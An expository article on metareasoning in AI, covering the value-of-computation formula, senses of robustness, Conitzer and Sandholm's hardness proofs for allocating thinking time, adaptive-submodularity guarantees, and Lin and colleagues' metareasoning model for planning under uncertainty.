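# Metareasoning as a Tool for Robustness

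## What metareasoning is and how the value of thinking is measured

Metareasoning is reasoning about reasoning. A system that metareasons decides which computations to perform, when to stop computing and act, and what to do when its reasoning seems to have gone wrong. Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science study it because thinking takes time, energy and memory, and an agent (a person or machine that has to act) never has enough of these to think everything through. The related term metacognition covers the human skills of this kind. Examples in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science include judging whether a problem is within one's reach and whether one's solution is likely to be correct.

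Metareasoning research distinguishes the object level, the reasoning that solves the task, from the meta level, the reasoning that monitors and controls it. A chess player who compares two opening moves is working at the object level. The same player works at the meta level when deciding whether the choice of opening deserves any thought, an example from Schut and Wooldridge's *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, measured thinking time in over 12 million online games. They found that players thought longer in positions where more computation was more beneficial, and that this relationship was stronger in better players. According to the Chess.com article *Science of Chess*, they measured the benefit by having a chess engine pick one move after a search of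 depth 1 and another after a search of depth 15, then taking the difference in value between the two moves, as judged by the deeper search.

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a program that gives advice in intensive care. In one example, a 75-year-old patient suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing, she risks cardiac arrest without a ventilator. If they are not failing, the ventilator may mean a long hospital stay and a risk of fatal pneumonia. At the object level, the program calculates the probability of respiratory failure from a network of 37 linked medical variables, and it narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds on that probability as it runs. On the hardware of the day, the gap halved about every 36 seconds. At the meta level, the program evaluates after each slice of calculation whether another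 slice is worth the delay to the patient. In preliminary tests, the estimate could cross the threshold for treatment well before the full calculation finished.

Metareasoning consists of this sort of control and of monitoring, in which the meta level collects information about how the object level is doing and looks for the cause when reasoning fails. Cox and Raja, in *Metareasoning*, call monitoring the less well studied half. Monitoring is important for robustness because an agent can hardly recover from an error in its reasoning without some sign of the error.

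In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that decision-makers lack the time and knowledge to optimise, so they "satisfice", meaning they search until they find something good enough. Horvitz and his co-authors credit the statistician I. J. Good with the decision-theoretic version of this idea. In 1952 Good distinguished Type I rationality, which ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, from Type II rationality, which accounts for them, and in 1968 he applied the idea to a chess program's search. From 1987 Horvitz studied how to control computation when resources are scarce, first in sorting, searching and medical inference. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then set out a general theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), and later work usually starts from their definition of the value of a computation.

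### The value of a computation

The definition treats a computation as an action like any other, with a benefit and a price. The benefit is that the agent may end up choosing something better. For a computation $c$,

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a U(a \mid \text{beliefs after } c)\right] - \max_a U(a \mid \text{beliefs now}) - \text{cost}(c)$$

where $U$ is the expected worth of an action $a$ on the beliefs in question. The first term is the expected value of the best action after the computation, the second is the value of the action that now looks best, and the third is the price of thinking. The expectation in the first term is there because the agent does not know in advance what the computation will turn up. It has to average over the possible results, and for each result assume that it will then pick the best action.

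Suppose action A is worth 10 for certain. Action B is worth 20 with probability 0.2 and 5 otherwise, which makes 8 on average, so an agent that must act at once takes A. If the agent first works out B's true value, it switches to B when B is worth 20 and otherwise stays with A. Its expected result is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12, a gain of 2 over acting at once. If the calculation itself reduces the result by 1, the agent still gains 1 by thinking, but if it reduces the result by 3, the agent loses 1 and should take A without calculating.

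All of the gain comes from cases in which the agent changes its choice. A calculation that made the estimate of B's value more precise but could never raise it above 10 would be worth nothing. The ventilator program can therefore stop early, once more calculation is unlikely to move the probability across the treatment threshold, because the extra precision would have almost no value to the patient.

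The calculation above omits the computation the agent needs to decide whether to think. If that computation subtracts 0.5 from the agent's result, the net gain falls from 1 to 0.5 when thinking subtracts 1. When thinking subtracts 3, the agent correctly decides not to think but ends up with 9.5, while an agent that acts without considering whether to think ends up with 10.

### Three meanings of robustness

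A claim that metareasoning makes a system robust can mean at least three different things.

Robustness can mean that a system tolerates errors in its own reasoning. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues define it roughly this way in *On Robustness*, as performance that hardly suffers when a model's parameters are wrong. It can also mean that the system tolerates changes in its environment. *The metacognitive loop I* defines a perturbation as any change, in the world or in the system, that affects performance, and perturbation tolerance as the ability to return quickly to the expected level afterwards. Finally, robustness can mean that the system withstands an adversary who picks inputs to make it fail. Unlike errors and environmental changes, an adversary seeks out the system's weak points, and can also attack the meta level, for instance with an input that keeps the system thinking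 until its deadline has passed. Evidence of robustness in one of these senses is therefore weak evidence for the others.

Nor does the best strategy on average have to be the most robust one. In the example, the probability of 0.2 was presumably an estimate, and estimates can be wrong. Here is what each strategy earns on average for three possible true values of that probability, leaving aside the cost of deciding:

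| Strategy | True probability 0 | True probability 0.2 | True probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take B without checking | 5 | 8 | 18.5 |
| Check B at a cost of 1, then choose | 9 | 11 | 18 |

If 0.2 is right, checking is the best strategy, but which strategy is most robust depends on which loss the agent is trying to avoid. Taking A is the only strategy that guarantees 10, so an agent that must not fall below 10 should prefer it. An agent more worried about missing a good option should check, because checking is within 1 of the best strategy in every column.

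The example also shows how metareasoning can fail to protect an agent from a mistaken belief. Suppose the true probability is 0.2 but the agent believes it is 0.5. It expects 12.5 from B and 15 from checking first, so it checks and earns 11 on average after the cost of 1. If it instead believes the probability is 0.9, it expects 18.5 from B and 19 from checking. The gain of 0.5 is less than the cost, so it skips the check, takes B and earns 8 on average. Metareasoning protected the agent from the moderate error but not the large one, because the meta level used the same wrong belief as the object level. To guard against overconfidence, a controller needs a source of information that is not affected by it.

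Nobandegani et al. describe a real example of the gap between optimal and robust methods. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize in economics for a method of dividing money optimally between investments, given their expected returns and how these vary together. For his own retirement, he split his money equally between the options. His method is optimal only if its inputs are right, and investors have to estimate those from limited data. With 50 investments, the method would need about 500 years of stock data to beat the equal split.

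Nobandegani and colleagues also argue that a method can be simple and need little computation without being robust. Their example is a formula with a single adjustable number that can fit any scatter plot but goes badly wrong if the number is slightly off. They suspect that some metareasoning methods are fragile too. A model that picks a strategy by predicting how well each one will do on the problem at hand depends on accurate predictions, which are hard to make in a complicated environment. This is an informal judgement, and they did not test the model, but it fits the example above.

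### Sequences of computations and hard problems

The formula so far values each computation as if the agent would act right after it. This myopic rule can make the agent stop thinking too soon. Suppose B is worth 20 if two independent facts both hold, each with probability one half, and nothing otherwise. Checking a fact subtracts 0.5 from the agent's total value. If the agent checks the first fact and it holds, B's expected value rises to 10, which only equals A's. The first check alone therefore brings no gain, so an agent following the myopic rule skips it. But an agent that checks the first fact, and then the second if the first holds, has an expected value of 12.5 before deducting an average of 0.75 for the checks. That leaves 11.75, which is 1.75 more than it would get by choosing A immediately.

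*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. Researchers usually formalize this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making a series of choices under uncertainty. It specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines a metalevel Markov decision process as one in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations, plus a special action that stops thinking. Each computation has a negative reward, which is its cost. The reward for stopping is the expected value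 of the best course of action given the agent's current beliefs.

Solving this process exactly would give perfect metareasoning, but this is usually infeasible because the number of possible sequences grows very fast with the number of computations available. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes the value of computation as intractable in general but possible to approximate, for example by the myopic value. Russell and Wefald's earlier method makes the same compromise by considering single steps and treating each as if an action would follow immediately.

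"Intractable" has a precise meaning in computer science, and proofs that metareasoning is hard rely on a few terms:

- An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists take this as the rough boundary of what is practical.
- A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most experts think that none exists.
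- A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. These problems include all the ones in the previous definition and are probably harder still.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the most difficult inputs of each size. For example, exact inference in networks like the ventilator program's medical one is NP-hard, so the time an algorithm needs may grow exponentially with the size of the network. The program still gave useful bounds in about a minute because its designers accepted an approximate answer and worked with one particular network. If P ≠ NP, as experts believe, a hardness proof rules out an efficient method that is exact on every input, but it doesn't rule out efficient methods that are approximate or work on a restricted set of problems.

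### What the controller costs

Metareasoning is meant to save computation, but it also uses computation. Russell and Subramanian observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that the meta-level problem is often harder than the object-level problem it is meant to control. Adding another level to manage the first controller doesn't remove the difficulty, because that level also needs time. Russell and Subramanian's answer is bounded optimality, which looks for the best program a given machine can run instead of the best deliberation for each decision.

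Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, account for the time a controller spends deciding how long to calculate. In one of their models, the quality of an answer rises towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly, while each second of delay subtracts a fixed amount from the answer's value. If that amount is 0.04, it is best to calculate for 9.16 seconds, which leaves a net value of 0.23. If the amount is doubled, it is best to stop after 2.23 seconds, and the net value is only 0.02. Both figures assume that the controller finds the stopping time in a hundredth of a second. The controller could take nearly six seconds longer in the first case before the whole gain was lost, but only about 0.27 seconds longer in the second, so an agent under more time pressure has much less time to decide how to limit its thinking, even though it has more reason to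 do so.

One response is to do most of the computation in advance. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman proposed using the system's idle time to study how inference methods behave and storing the results, so that the controller has little left to calculate when it must decide. Another is to accept a crude controller. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that some metareasoning can work better than either none or an attempt at optimal metareasoning, and cites planners with myopic controllers that outperformed planners without any.

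Even a controller that uses few resources is worthwhile only if its choices gain more than it uses. In the earlier example with actions A and B, suppose that learning B's value reduces the agent's reward by 1 in half of cases and by 3 in the other half. An agent that never thinks earns 10. One that always thinks earns 12 minus an average reduction of 2, also 10. An agent that first checks how large the reduction will be, and thinks only when it is 1, earns 10.5 on average. If checking itself reduces the reward by 0.5, the average falls to 10, so the controller provides no net gain even though it makes the right choice every time.

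## Dividing limited thinking time: three problems proved hard

The agents in these examples had so few computations to choose from that a controller could compare every possible plan. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm proved that even three simple versions of the controller's task are, in general, hard to solve exactly. The three tasks are dividing time among several problems, choosing which options to evaluate, and choosing tests to find out what state the world is in. Most metareasoning systems have to do at least one of these, usually with complications that make the task no easier.

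Each proof is a reduction, a way to rewrite any instance of a well-known hard problem as an instance of the metareasoning problem with the same answer. A fast exact method for the metareasoning problem would also solve the well-known problem quickly, so the metareasoning problem is at least as hard.

### Dividing time among several problems

By midnight, a newspaper company has the next day's orders from stands in three cities, and its trucks in each city need their routes by 5 a.m. The company has default routes, which it can improve with an anytime algorithm. Such an algorithm gives an answer whenever it is stopped, usually a better one the longer it has run. For each city, a performance profile gives the saving to expect after a given running time. Conitzer and Sandholm assume that these profiles are exactly right, which makes the company's task easier than it would be in practice.

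With five hours, the company can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all six on the third city. The company therefore can't get the best six-hour plan by adding an hour to the five-hour plan. If it has already spent a few hours on the first city when it learns that the trucks can wait until 6 a.m., it can no longer save 4.

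In general, the agent has $m$ problems with profiles $f_1, \dots, f_m$ and a budget of $N$ steps, and the question is whether it can divide the steps so that the total quality reaches a target $K$. Conitzer and Sandholm reduce the knapsack problem to this one. In the knapsack problem, each item $i$ has a weight $c_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the question is whether some set of items weighs at most $C$ and is worth at least $V$. They turn each item into a problem with this profile:

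$$f_i(n) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } n \le c_i \\ n - c_i & \text{if } c_i < n \le c_i + v_i \\ v_i & \text{if } n > c_i + v_i \end{cases}$$

The algorithm first spends $c_i$ steps on setup, during which the answer doesn't improve. Quality then rises by one unit per step until it reaches $v_i$, after which further steps are useless. The budget is $C + V$ steps and the target is $V$. To reach the target, the agent must spend $V$ steps in the productive phases, which leaves at most $C$ for setup. It therefore needs a set of problems whose setup times add up to at most $C$ and whose maximum qualities add up to at least $V$, and finding such a set is the knapsack problem.

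Suppose one problem needs 3 steps of setup and can then gain 4, a second needs 2 and can gain 3, and a third needs 4 and can gain 6. With $C = 5$ and $V = 7$, the budget is 12 steps. The agent reaches the target of 7 if it works on the first two, because 5 steps of setup leave 7 productive ones. No choice that includes the third problem reaches the target, even though that problem has the largest possible gain. It can gain only 6 alone, and pairing it with either of the others takes at least 6 steps of setup, which leaves at most 6 productive ones.

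Conitzer and Sandholm note that this hardness is weak, meaning it may depend on very large numbers in the input. If time is divided into whole steps, a controller can fill in a table of the best total quality achievable with each amount of time up to the budget, first for one problem, then for the first two, and so on. This takes at most about $mN^2$ operations. For the newspaper company, planning in minutes gives 300 steps for three cities, so the table needs at most about 270,000 operations, which take a modern computer a fraction of a second. The theorem is therefore no obstacle to the company, whose main difficulty would be that nobody can predict the savings exactly.

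The problem is also solvable in polynomial time if every profile is concave, meaning that each extra step improves the answer by no more than the step before. Conitzer and Sandholm credit this result to Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean. The controller can give each step to the problem whose answer will improve most. This works because a small gain on a problem is never followed by a larger one. But real profiles are often not concave throughout. Many algorithms have a setup phase, and some start improving again after they stall. For example, a route planner may first try exchanging two links of a route at a time, then find new improvements when it switches to exchanging three.

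Shahaf and Horvitz (2009), in *Investigations of Continual Computation*, consider an agent that uses idle time to prepare for problems that might arrive later. To minimise the expected delay when the next problem arrives, the agent should work on the most likely problem until it is solved, then on the next most likely, and so on. This policy needs only the order of the probabilities, so errors in them do no harm unless they change the order. The task becomes NP-hard if problems share subtasks that the agent must complete in a certain order. It is also NP-hard for profiles of arbitrary shape, which they prove with the same knapsack construction.

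For arbitrary profiles that never fall, they give an approximate method. It treats "spend $k$ steps on problem $i$" as a single option, so it can allocate a whole setup phase at once. It builds one plan by repeatedly choosing the option with the largest gain per step and another by choosing the largest gain regardless of time, then keeps the better plan. This achieves at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1/e)$, or about 32%, of the optimum, in time proportional to the number of steps times the number of problems. A slower method guarantees 63%. Since the table finds the exact optimum in time proportional to the square of the number of steps, the faster approximation is mainly useful when the number of steps is very large.

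Shahaf and Horvitz also simulated an agent that fetched web pages before anyone asked for them, using data on how often real pages changed. Fetching more of a page had diminishing returns. Most of the time, the agent did 10–30% better than one that waited for requests. At some points it did worse, because it was preparing for future requests while current ones waited.

### Choosing which option to evaluate

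In Conitzer and Sandholm's next example, a robot looking for precious metals can dig at one site at most. It earns 5 for finding gold, 3 for silver, 2 for copper, 0 for digging and finding nothing, and 1 for not digging. Site A has gold with probability 1/8, site B has silver with probability 1/2, and site C has copper with probability 1/2. Without any tests, the robot should dig for silver, which earns 1.5 on average.

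The robot has 5 units of time for tests. The silver test takes 3 units and the copper test takes 2, and both are always right. The gold test takes 2 units and is right 14 times out of 15. Because gold is rare, a positive result still leaves a one in three chance that there is none, so digging at A after a positive test is worth 5 × 2/3, or about 3.33. The robot has time for any two tests but not for all three. These are the average earnings from each plan, calculated from the paper's numbers:

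| Plan | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| No tests, dig for silver | 1.50 |
| Test gold and copper | 2.03 |
| Test gold and silver | 2.23 |
| Test silver and copper | 2.25 |
| Test silver, then gold if there is silver and copper if there isn't | 2.28 |

The last plan is optimal. If the robot finds silver, it has a site worth 3, so testing for copper, which is worth only 2, would be pointless. A positive gold test could still change its choice. If there is no silver, the robot's best option is worth 1, and a copper test raises its average to 1.5, compared with 1.41 for a gold test.

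Letting the first result decide the second test raises the earnings by only about 1% here, while testing at all raises them by half. A myopic rule would also find the optimal plan. On its own, the silver test raises the average by 0.5, the gold test by 0.32 and the copper test by 0.25, so the rule starts with silver. It then picks the right second test whatever the silver test shows.

In the general problem, each option has a tree of possible test results. Each further step takes some amount of time, each result has a probability, and the end of each branch gives the option's value. The agent chooses which option to test next, but not how to test it. The trees can also represent thinking, with computations in place of tests, as long as updating beliefs after a step is easy compared with evaluating the option. A complete plan may be exponentially long because it has to cover every combination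 of results, so Conitzer and Sandholm ask only whether some optimal plan begins by testing a particular option.

Even this is NP-hard, and it remains so when each option needs at most one test, each test has two possible results and settles the option's value, and the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1.

The proof again uses the knapsack problem. One option is worth 0 for certain. All the others are probably worth −1 but have a small chance of being worth 1, so the agent would never choose one of them without testing it. Its expected reward is therefore the chance that at least one of its tests finds a 1. For each knapsack item, Conitzer and Sandholm create an option whose test takes time $c_i$ and finds a 1 with a tiny probability proportional to $v_i$. Because these probabilities are tiny, the chance of finding at least one 1 is nearly their sum. With probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, it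 is 0.0298. The best set of tests is therefore close to the most valuable set of items that fits in the knapsack.

Conitzer and Sandholm add two options to turn this into a question about which test to run first. One has a test that takes one unit of the budget, and the other has a test that takes all $C + 1$ units. They set the full-budget test's chance of success so that the one-unit test does at least as well if the agent can combine it with items worth $V$, and worse if the agent can add only items worth $V - 1$. Some optimal plan therefore begins with the one-unit test if and only if the knapsack problem has a solution.

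In these instances, the results never affect which test should come next, except that the agent can stop once it finds a 1. Choosing tests is therefore hard even when the agent only needs a fixed list and doesn't have to plan for different results. The proof again establishes only weak hardness, because it reduces from the knapsack problem. Conitzer and Sandholm suspect that the unrestricted problem may be harder, perhaps PSPACE-complete, but leave the question open.

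### Choosing tests to identify the state of the world

A test for silver gives the robot no information about the copper site. When all the tests are about the same unknown, adapting to the results can matter far more. In an example from *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010), a threshold lies somewhere in a row of positions, and testing a position shows which side the threshold is on. With 1,000 positions, an agent that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs about 10 tests, while one that fixes the order of its tests in advance needs at least 125 on average.

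Conitzer and Sandholm's example is a robot that comes to a gap in the floor. The gap is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase earns 2, jumping over a hole earns 1 and walking away earns 0. Any other move destroys the robot, so it should act only if it is certain what the gap is. It can run three tests:

- It can check whether it is inside a building. If it is, the gap must be a staircase. If it isn't, the gap could be anything.
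- It can drop a small item and listen for it to land. A sound means a staircase or a hole, and silence means a hole or a canyon.
- It can check whether there is a way around the gap. If there is, the gap is a staircase or a hole. If there isn't, it could be anything.

If a test can give more than one result for a kind of gap, each result is equally likely. With time for one test, the robot should check whether it is in a building, because neither of the other tests can identify the kind of gap on its own. That test earns 1/3 on average.

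With time for two different tests, the robot should start by dropping the item. If it hears a sound, it should check whether it is in a building, and if it doesn't, it should look for a way around. When the gap is a staircase, the robot always hears a sound and then identifies the staircase half the time. When the gap is a hole, it identifies it only if it hears nothing and then finds a way around, which happens a quarter of the time. It never identifies a canyon, but it would gain nothing by doing so. The average is

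$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1\right) = \tfrac{5}{12}$$

If the robot starts with either of the other tests, it earns only 1/3. The myopic rule that worked for the metals fails here, because dropping the item has no value unless another test follows.

The plan also depends on the test results being correct. Suppose the gap is a staircase and the robot doesn't hear the item land. It rules out the staircase, looks for a way around, and half the time finds one. It then concludes that the gap is a hole, jumps, and is destroyed.

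The general problem has a set of possible states, each with a probability and a reward for identifying it with certainty. The agent may ask at most $N$ questions, and each answer rules out some states. Deciding whether any plan achieves a given average reward is NP-hard, even if the state determines the answer to every question.

The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to decide whether $M$ of the given subsets of a set together contain all its elements. Conitzer and Sandholm create a state for each element and one additional state, $b$, and the agent is rewarded only for identifying $b$. For each subset, the agent can ask whether the true state is in it. If the true state is $b$, every answer is no, and each no rules out the elements of the subset asked about. To be certain of $b$, the agent has to rule out every element, so the subsets it asks about must cover the whole set. A mechanic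 who must certify that a machine has no faults is in a similar position if each check can exclude only certain faults. The proof needs no large numbers, so the hardness is not the weak kind.

The problem is PSPACE-hard when a state allows several answers and chance picks among them. Conitzer and Sandholm consider this their most significant result. Their proof uses a game in which a player and chance take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. The player wins if every clause of the formula holds at the end, and the question is whether the player can win with probability at least one half.

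Suppose the clauses are "$x$ or $y$" and "not $x$ or not $y$", and chance sets $y$ before the player sets $x$. The player can always win by setting $x$ to the opposite of $y$, but would win only half the time if $x$ had to be set first. A good strategy therefore has to specify a response to each chance move, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of variables.

In the reduction, each clause becomes a state that the agent has to rule out, and there is again a valuable state $b$. For each of the player's variables, the agent can ask one of two questions, one for setting the variable to true and one for setting it to false. If the true state is $b$, chance then picks one of two answers, one for each value of the next chance variable. The answer rules out the clauses satisfied by the value chosen for either variable. By the end, the agent can be certain of $b$ only if the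 chosen values satisfy every clause.

The agent might cheat by asking its questions in a different order, so Conitzer and Sandholm add more states with very large rewards, which the agent can be sure of identifying only if it asks the questions in the right order. If it risks missing even one of these states, its average reward falls below the target.

They also show that the hardness doesn't depend on unusual probabilities or rewards. Only the product of a state's probability and its reward affects the average, so any instance is equivalent to one with equally likely states, or to one with equal rewards. This also means that overestimating a state's probability by some factor distorts the choice of tests as much as overestimating its reward by that factor.

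### What approximate methods can guarantee

These hardness proofs concern only exact solutions in the worst case, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend their results as an argument against metareasoning. The directions they suggest include fast methods for special cases and approximate methods that are always fast.

Golovin and Krause identify a condition under which a simple greedy policy is provably close to optimal. Let $\Delta(e \mid \psi)$ be the expected gain from test $e$ when the agent has already seen the results $\psi$. The objective is adaptive submodular if

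$$\Delta(e \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(e \mid \psi') \quad \text{whenever } \psi' \text{ includes all the results in } \psi$$

If a test never becomes more valuable because of what other tests have revealed, and expected gains are never negative, an agent that always picks the test with the largest expected gain achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best policy achieves with the same number of tests. With twice as many tests as the best policy, it achieves at least 86% as much. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$ with an equal number of tests.

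This covers part of the problem of choosing which option to evaluate. Suppose each option has one test that settles its value, the tests take equal time, and their results are independent. Suppose also that the agent has a safe fallback at least as good on average as any untested option. Its reward is then the larger of the fallback's value and the best value it has found. This objective is adaptive submodular, so the 63% guarantee applies. Conitzer and Sandholm's hard instances fall outside this case because their tests take different amounts of time.

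The guarantee also holds despite some errors in the agent's beliefs. If the agent's probability for each possible set of test results is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true one, the greedy policy still achieves at least 49% of the optimum. But if the agent assigns zero probability to something that can happen, this guarantee no longer applies.

Adaptive submodularity also reduces the computation the controller needs. Since the expected gain from a test can only fall, an old estimate of it is an upper limit. The controller can therefore skip any test whose old estimate is below the best up-to-date one without changing its choices. Golovin and Krause tested this on choosing which sensors to read when some may fail. It made the computation roughly 3.5 to 7 times faster with 46 temperature sensors in a laboratory, and 30 to 38 times faster with 357 traffic sensors on a Californian highway. The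 controller can also add up the largest current gains to get an upper limit on how much any policy could still achieve. In these experiments, that limit was tighter than the general guarantee.

The robot at the gap doesn't satisfy the condition. At the start, looking for a way around is worth nothing, because it can't identify the gap. After the robot drops the item and hears nothing, the same test is worth 1/6. Golovin and Krause show that without adaptive submodularity, even approximate solutions can be infeasible to compute. In their hardest instances, several test results together encode the location of a treasure, while smaller groups may reveal little about it. Under a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than a tiny fraction of the optimum on such problems, and the fraction shrinks almost in proportion to the number of tests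 available.

One way around this is to change the objective. Instead of earning a reward only when it is certain, the agent can measure progress by how much of the probability it has ruled out. If each hypothesis fixes the answer to every test, this objective is adaptive submodular. For yes-or-no tests, the greedy policy then picks the test that splits the remaining probability most evenly. Golovin and Krause prove that the average number of tests it needs to identify the truth is at most

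$$\left(\ln \frac{1}{p_{\min}} + 1\right)^2$$

times the minimum, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. They originally claimed a better bound, without the square, but in 2017 other researchers found an error in the proof. According to *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024), a logarithmic bound without the square, though with a factor of 4, now has a proof. It comes from *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022).

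Bounds that depend on $p_{\min}$ become weak when one hypothesis is very unlikely. If the least likely hypothesis has a probability of one in a million, Golovin and Krause's factor is about 220, although they show that the agent can reduce it by raising the smallest probabilities before it starts. The bound in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) does not depend on $p_{\min}$. Their policy picks the test that rules out the most hypotheses on average per unit of cost. With $m$ hypotheses, its average cost is at most $8(1 + \ln m)$ times the minimum, for any costs, probabilities and number of answers per test.

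For 100 hypotheses, that factor is about 45. This is a weak guarantee for a doctor choosing medical tests, though the policy may do much better on ordinary cases. If the hypotheses are equally likely and every test has two possible answers, an earlier result that Zhuo and Nagarajan cite reduces the factor to $\ln m$, or about 4.6. For arbitrary probabilities, guaranteeing a factor below $\ln m$ is NP-hard.

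Golovin and Krause also give a guarantee that applies when an adversary chooses the true hypothesis to make the agent run as many tests as possible. With 100 hypotheses that the agent treats as equally likely, the greedy policy needs at most about 10 times as many tests as the policy with the best worst case. They suggest that an agent without good probabilities should treat the hypotheses as equally likely, or as nearly so as the condition allows. The guarantee assumes truthful test results, so it does not cover an adversary who can falsify them.

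These bounds apply to a different problem from Conitzer and Sandholm's. They limit how much testing is done before the agent is certain, while the robot at the gap has to stop after two tests and needs the best chance of knowing by then. A policy that stays within a factor of 10 of the least testing needed for certainty may have identified nothing when time runs out.

The robot's tests also break the condition that each hypothesis fixes every answer, since an item dropped into a hole may or may not make a sound. *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (2023) covers tests whose answers are random for some hypotheses. It gives a method for instances that meet a sparsity condition. The method's cost is within a factor proportional to $\log m$ of the minimum, and it finds the true hypothesis with probability $1 - 1/m$. An agent can make errors rarer by repeating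 the procedure and taking the most frequent answer. This may be good enough for a system that can recover from a wrong answer, but the robot at the gap needs to be certain before it jumps.

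## A planning agent that pays for every moment of thought

The robot at the gap could use all of its testing time without losing anything, but most agents lose something while they think. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that plan a little, act, and then plan again. One example is a drone that, when it stops to plan, must either spend energy to hold its position or let gravity and the wind move it. Others are a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching and a probe that has to land on a comet before the comet flies out of range. These agents can't prepare a response to every situation in advance, so before each step they have to decide whether more planning would help more than the delay would hurt.

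### A decision process that includes the planner

Lin and colleagues start from a base problem, a Markov decision process in which the agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. One available action is to do nothing, and the agent can plan only while it does nothing. An idle agent may stay where it is or drift, depending on the problem, but it incurs the cost of that time step either way.

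The planner can be any deterministic program that solves the base problem and eventually finishes. Its configuration records all of its memory and the point it has reached in its instructions. The agent can pause the planner at any time, read a recommended action from the current configuration, and later resume from the same point.

The metareasoning problem is then a second Markov decision process:

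- Each state is a pair $(s, \chi)$, where $s$ is the state of the world and $\chi$ is the planner's configuration.
- In each state, the agent has only two choices. It can think, or it can take the action $f(s, \chi)$ that its current plan recommends.
- If it acts, the world changes as it would in the base problem, and the planner's configuration stays the same.
- If it thinks, the planner moves on to its next configuration, and the world changes as it does when the agent is idle.
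- Each step costs whatever acting or idling costs in the base problem.
- The process ends when the agent reaches the goal, whatever the planner's configuration.

In symbols, the probability of moving from one pair to another is

$$T^m\big((s,\chi),a,(s',\chi')\big) = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } a = f(s,\chi) \text{ and } \chi' = \chi \\ T(s,\text{idle},s') & \text{if } a = \text{idle and } \chi' \text{ follows } \chi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

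where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ in the base problem.

Suppose a drone's default route home takes 20 minutes. Each round of planning takes 3 minutes. The first round finds nothing better, but the second finds a route that takes 8 minutes. The best policy is to plan for two rounds and then fly, for a total of 14 minutes. If the drone drifts while it plans, the new route may take 15 minutes by the time the planner finds it. The total would then be 21 minutes, so the drone should leave at once on the default route.

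Lin and colleagues prove that the metareasoning problem belongs to the same class of decision processes as the base problem, as long as the planner finishes with a plan that always reaches the goal. Standard solution methods therefore apply to it. The best choice depends only on the current pair, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there.

### How hard the optimum is to find

The main theorem is that solving the metareasoning problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner on the base problem. To prove it, Lin and colleagues run the planner until it finishes and record every configuration. Because the planner is deterministic, the configurations form a single sequence. They pair each configuration with each state of the world, fill in the probabilities and costs, and solve the resulting process by linear programming, a standard optimisation method that takes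 polynomial time.

This only appears to conflict with the hardness results of Conitzer and Sandholm, because the two papers measure time against different things. Conitzer and Sandholm measure it against the length of the problem's description. A budget of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write down, so by their measure a method that needs a billion operations is exponentially slow. Lin and colleagues measure time against the planner's full run, so if that run takes a billion steps, a billion operations counts as fast. If the planner needs exponential time, the theorem allows the metareasoning to take exponential time too.

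The theorem also assumes an explicit list of the world's states. If an agent has 30 yes-or-no tests, each of which is unused, came out yes or came out no, there are about 200 trillion possible states of knowledge. Lin and colleagues' construction would have to list each of these as a state of the world, while Conitzer and Sandholm's description lists only the tests and the hypotheses. Lin and colleagues' agent also controls a single planner. An agent that divided its time among three planners with 1,000 configurations each would have to consider a billion combinations.

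A second theorem shows that the metareasoning problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Experts doubt that parallel processors can speed such problems up much. To prove the theorem, Lin and colleagues take an arbitrary base problem and add a corridor of extra states before its starting point. The agent moves along the corridor at no cost while it thinks, and the corridor is long enough for the planner to finish. They design the planner to ignore the corridor, which would otherwise lengthen its run. The best metareasoning policy then costs exactly as much as the best plan for the base problem, so a method that solves the metareasoning problem also solves the base problem.

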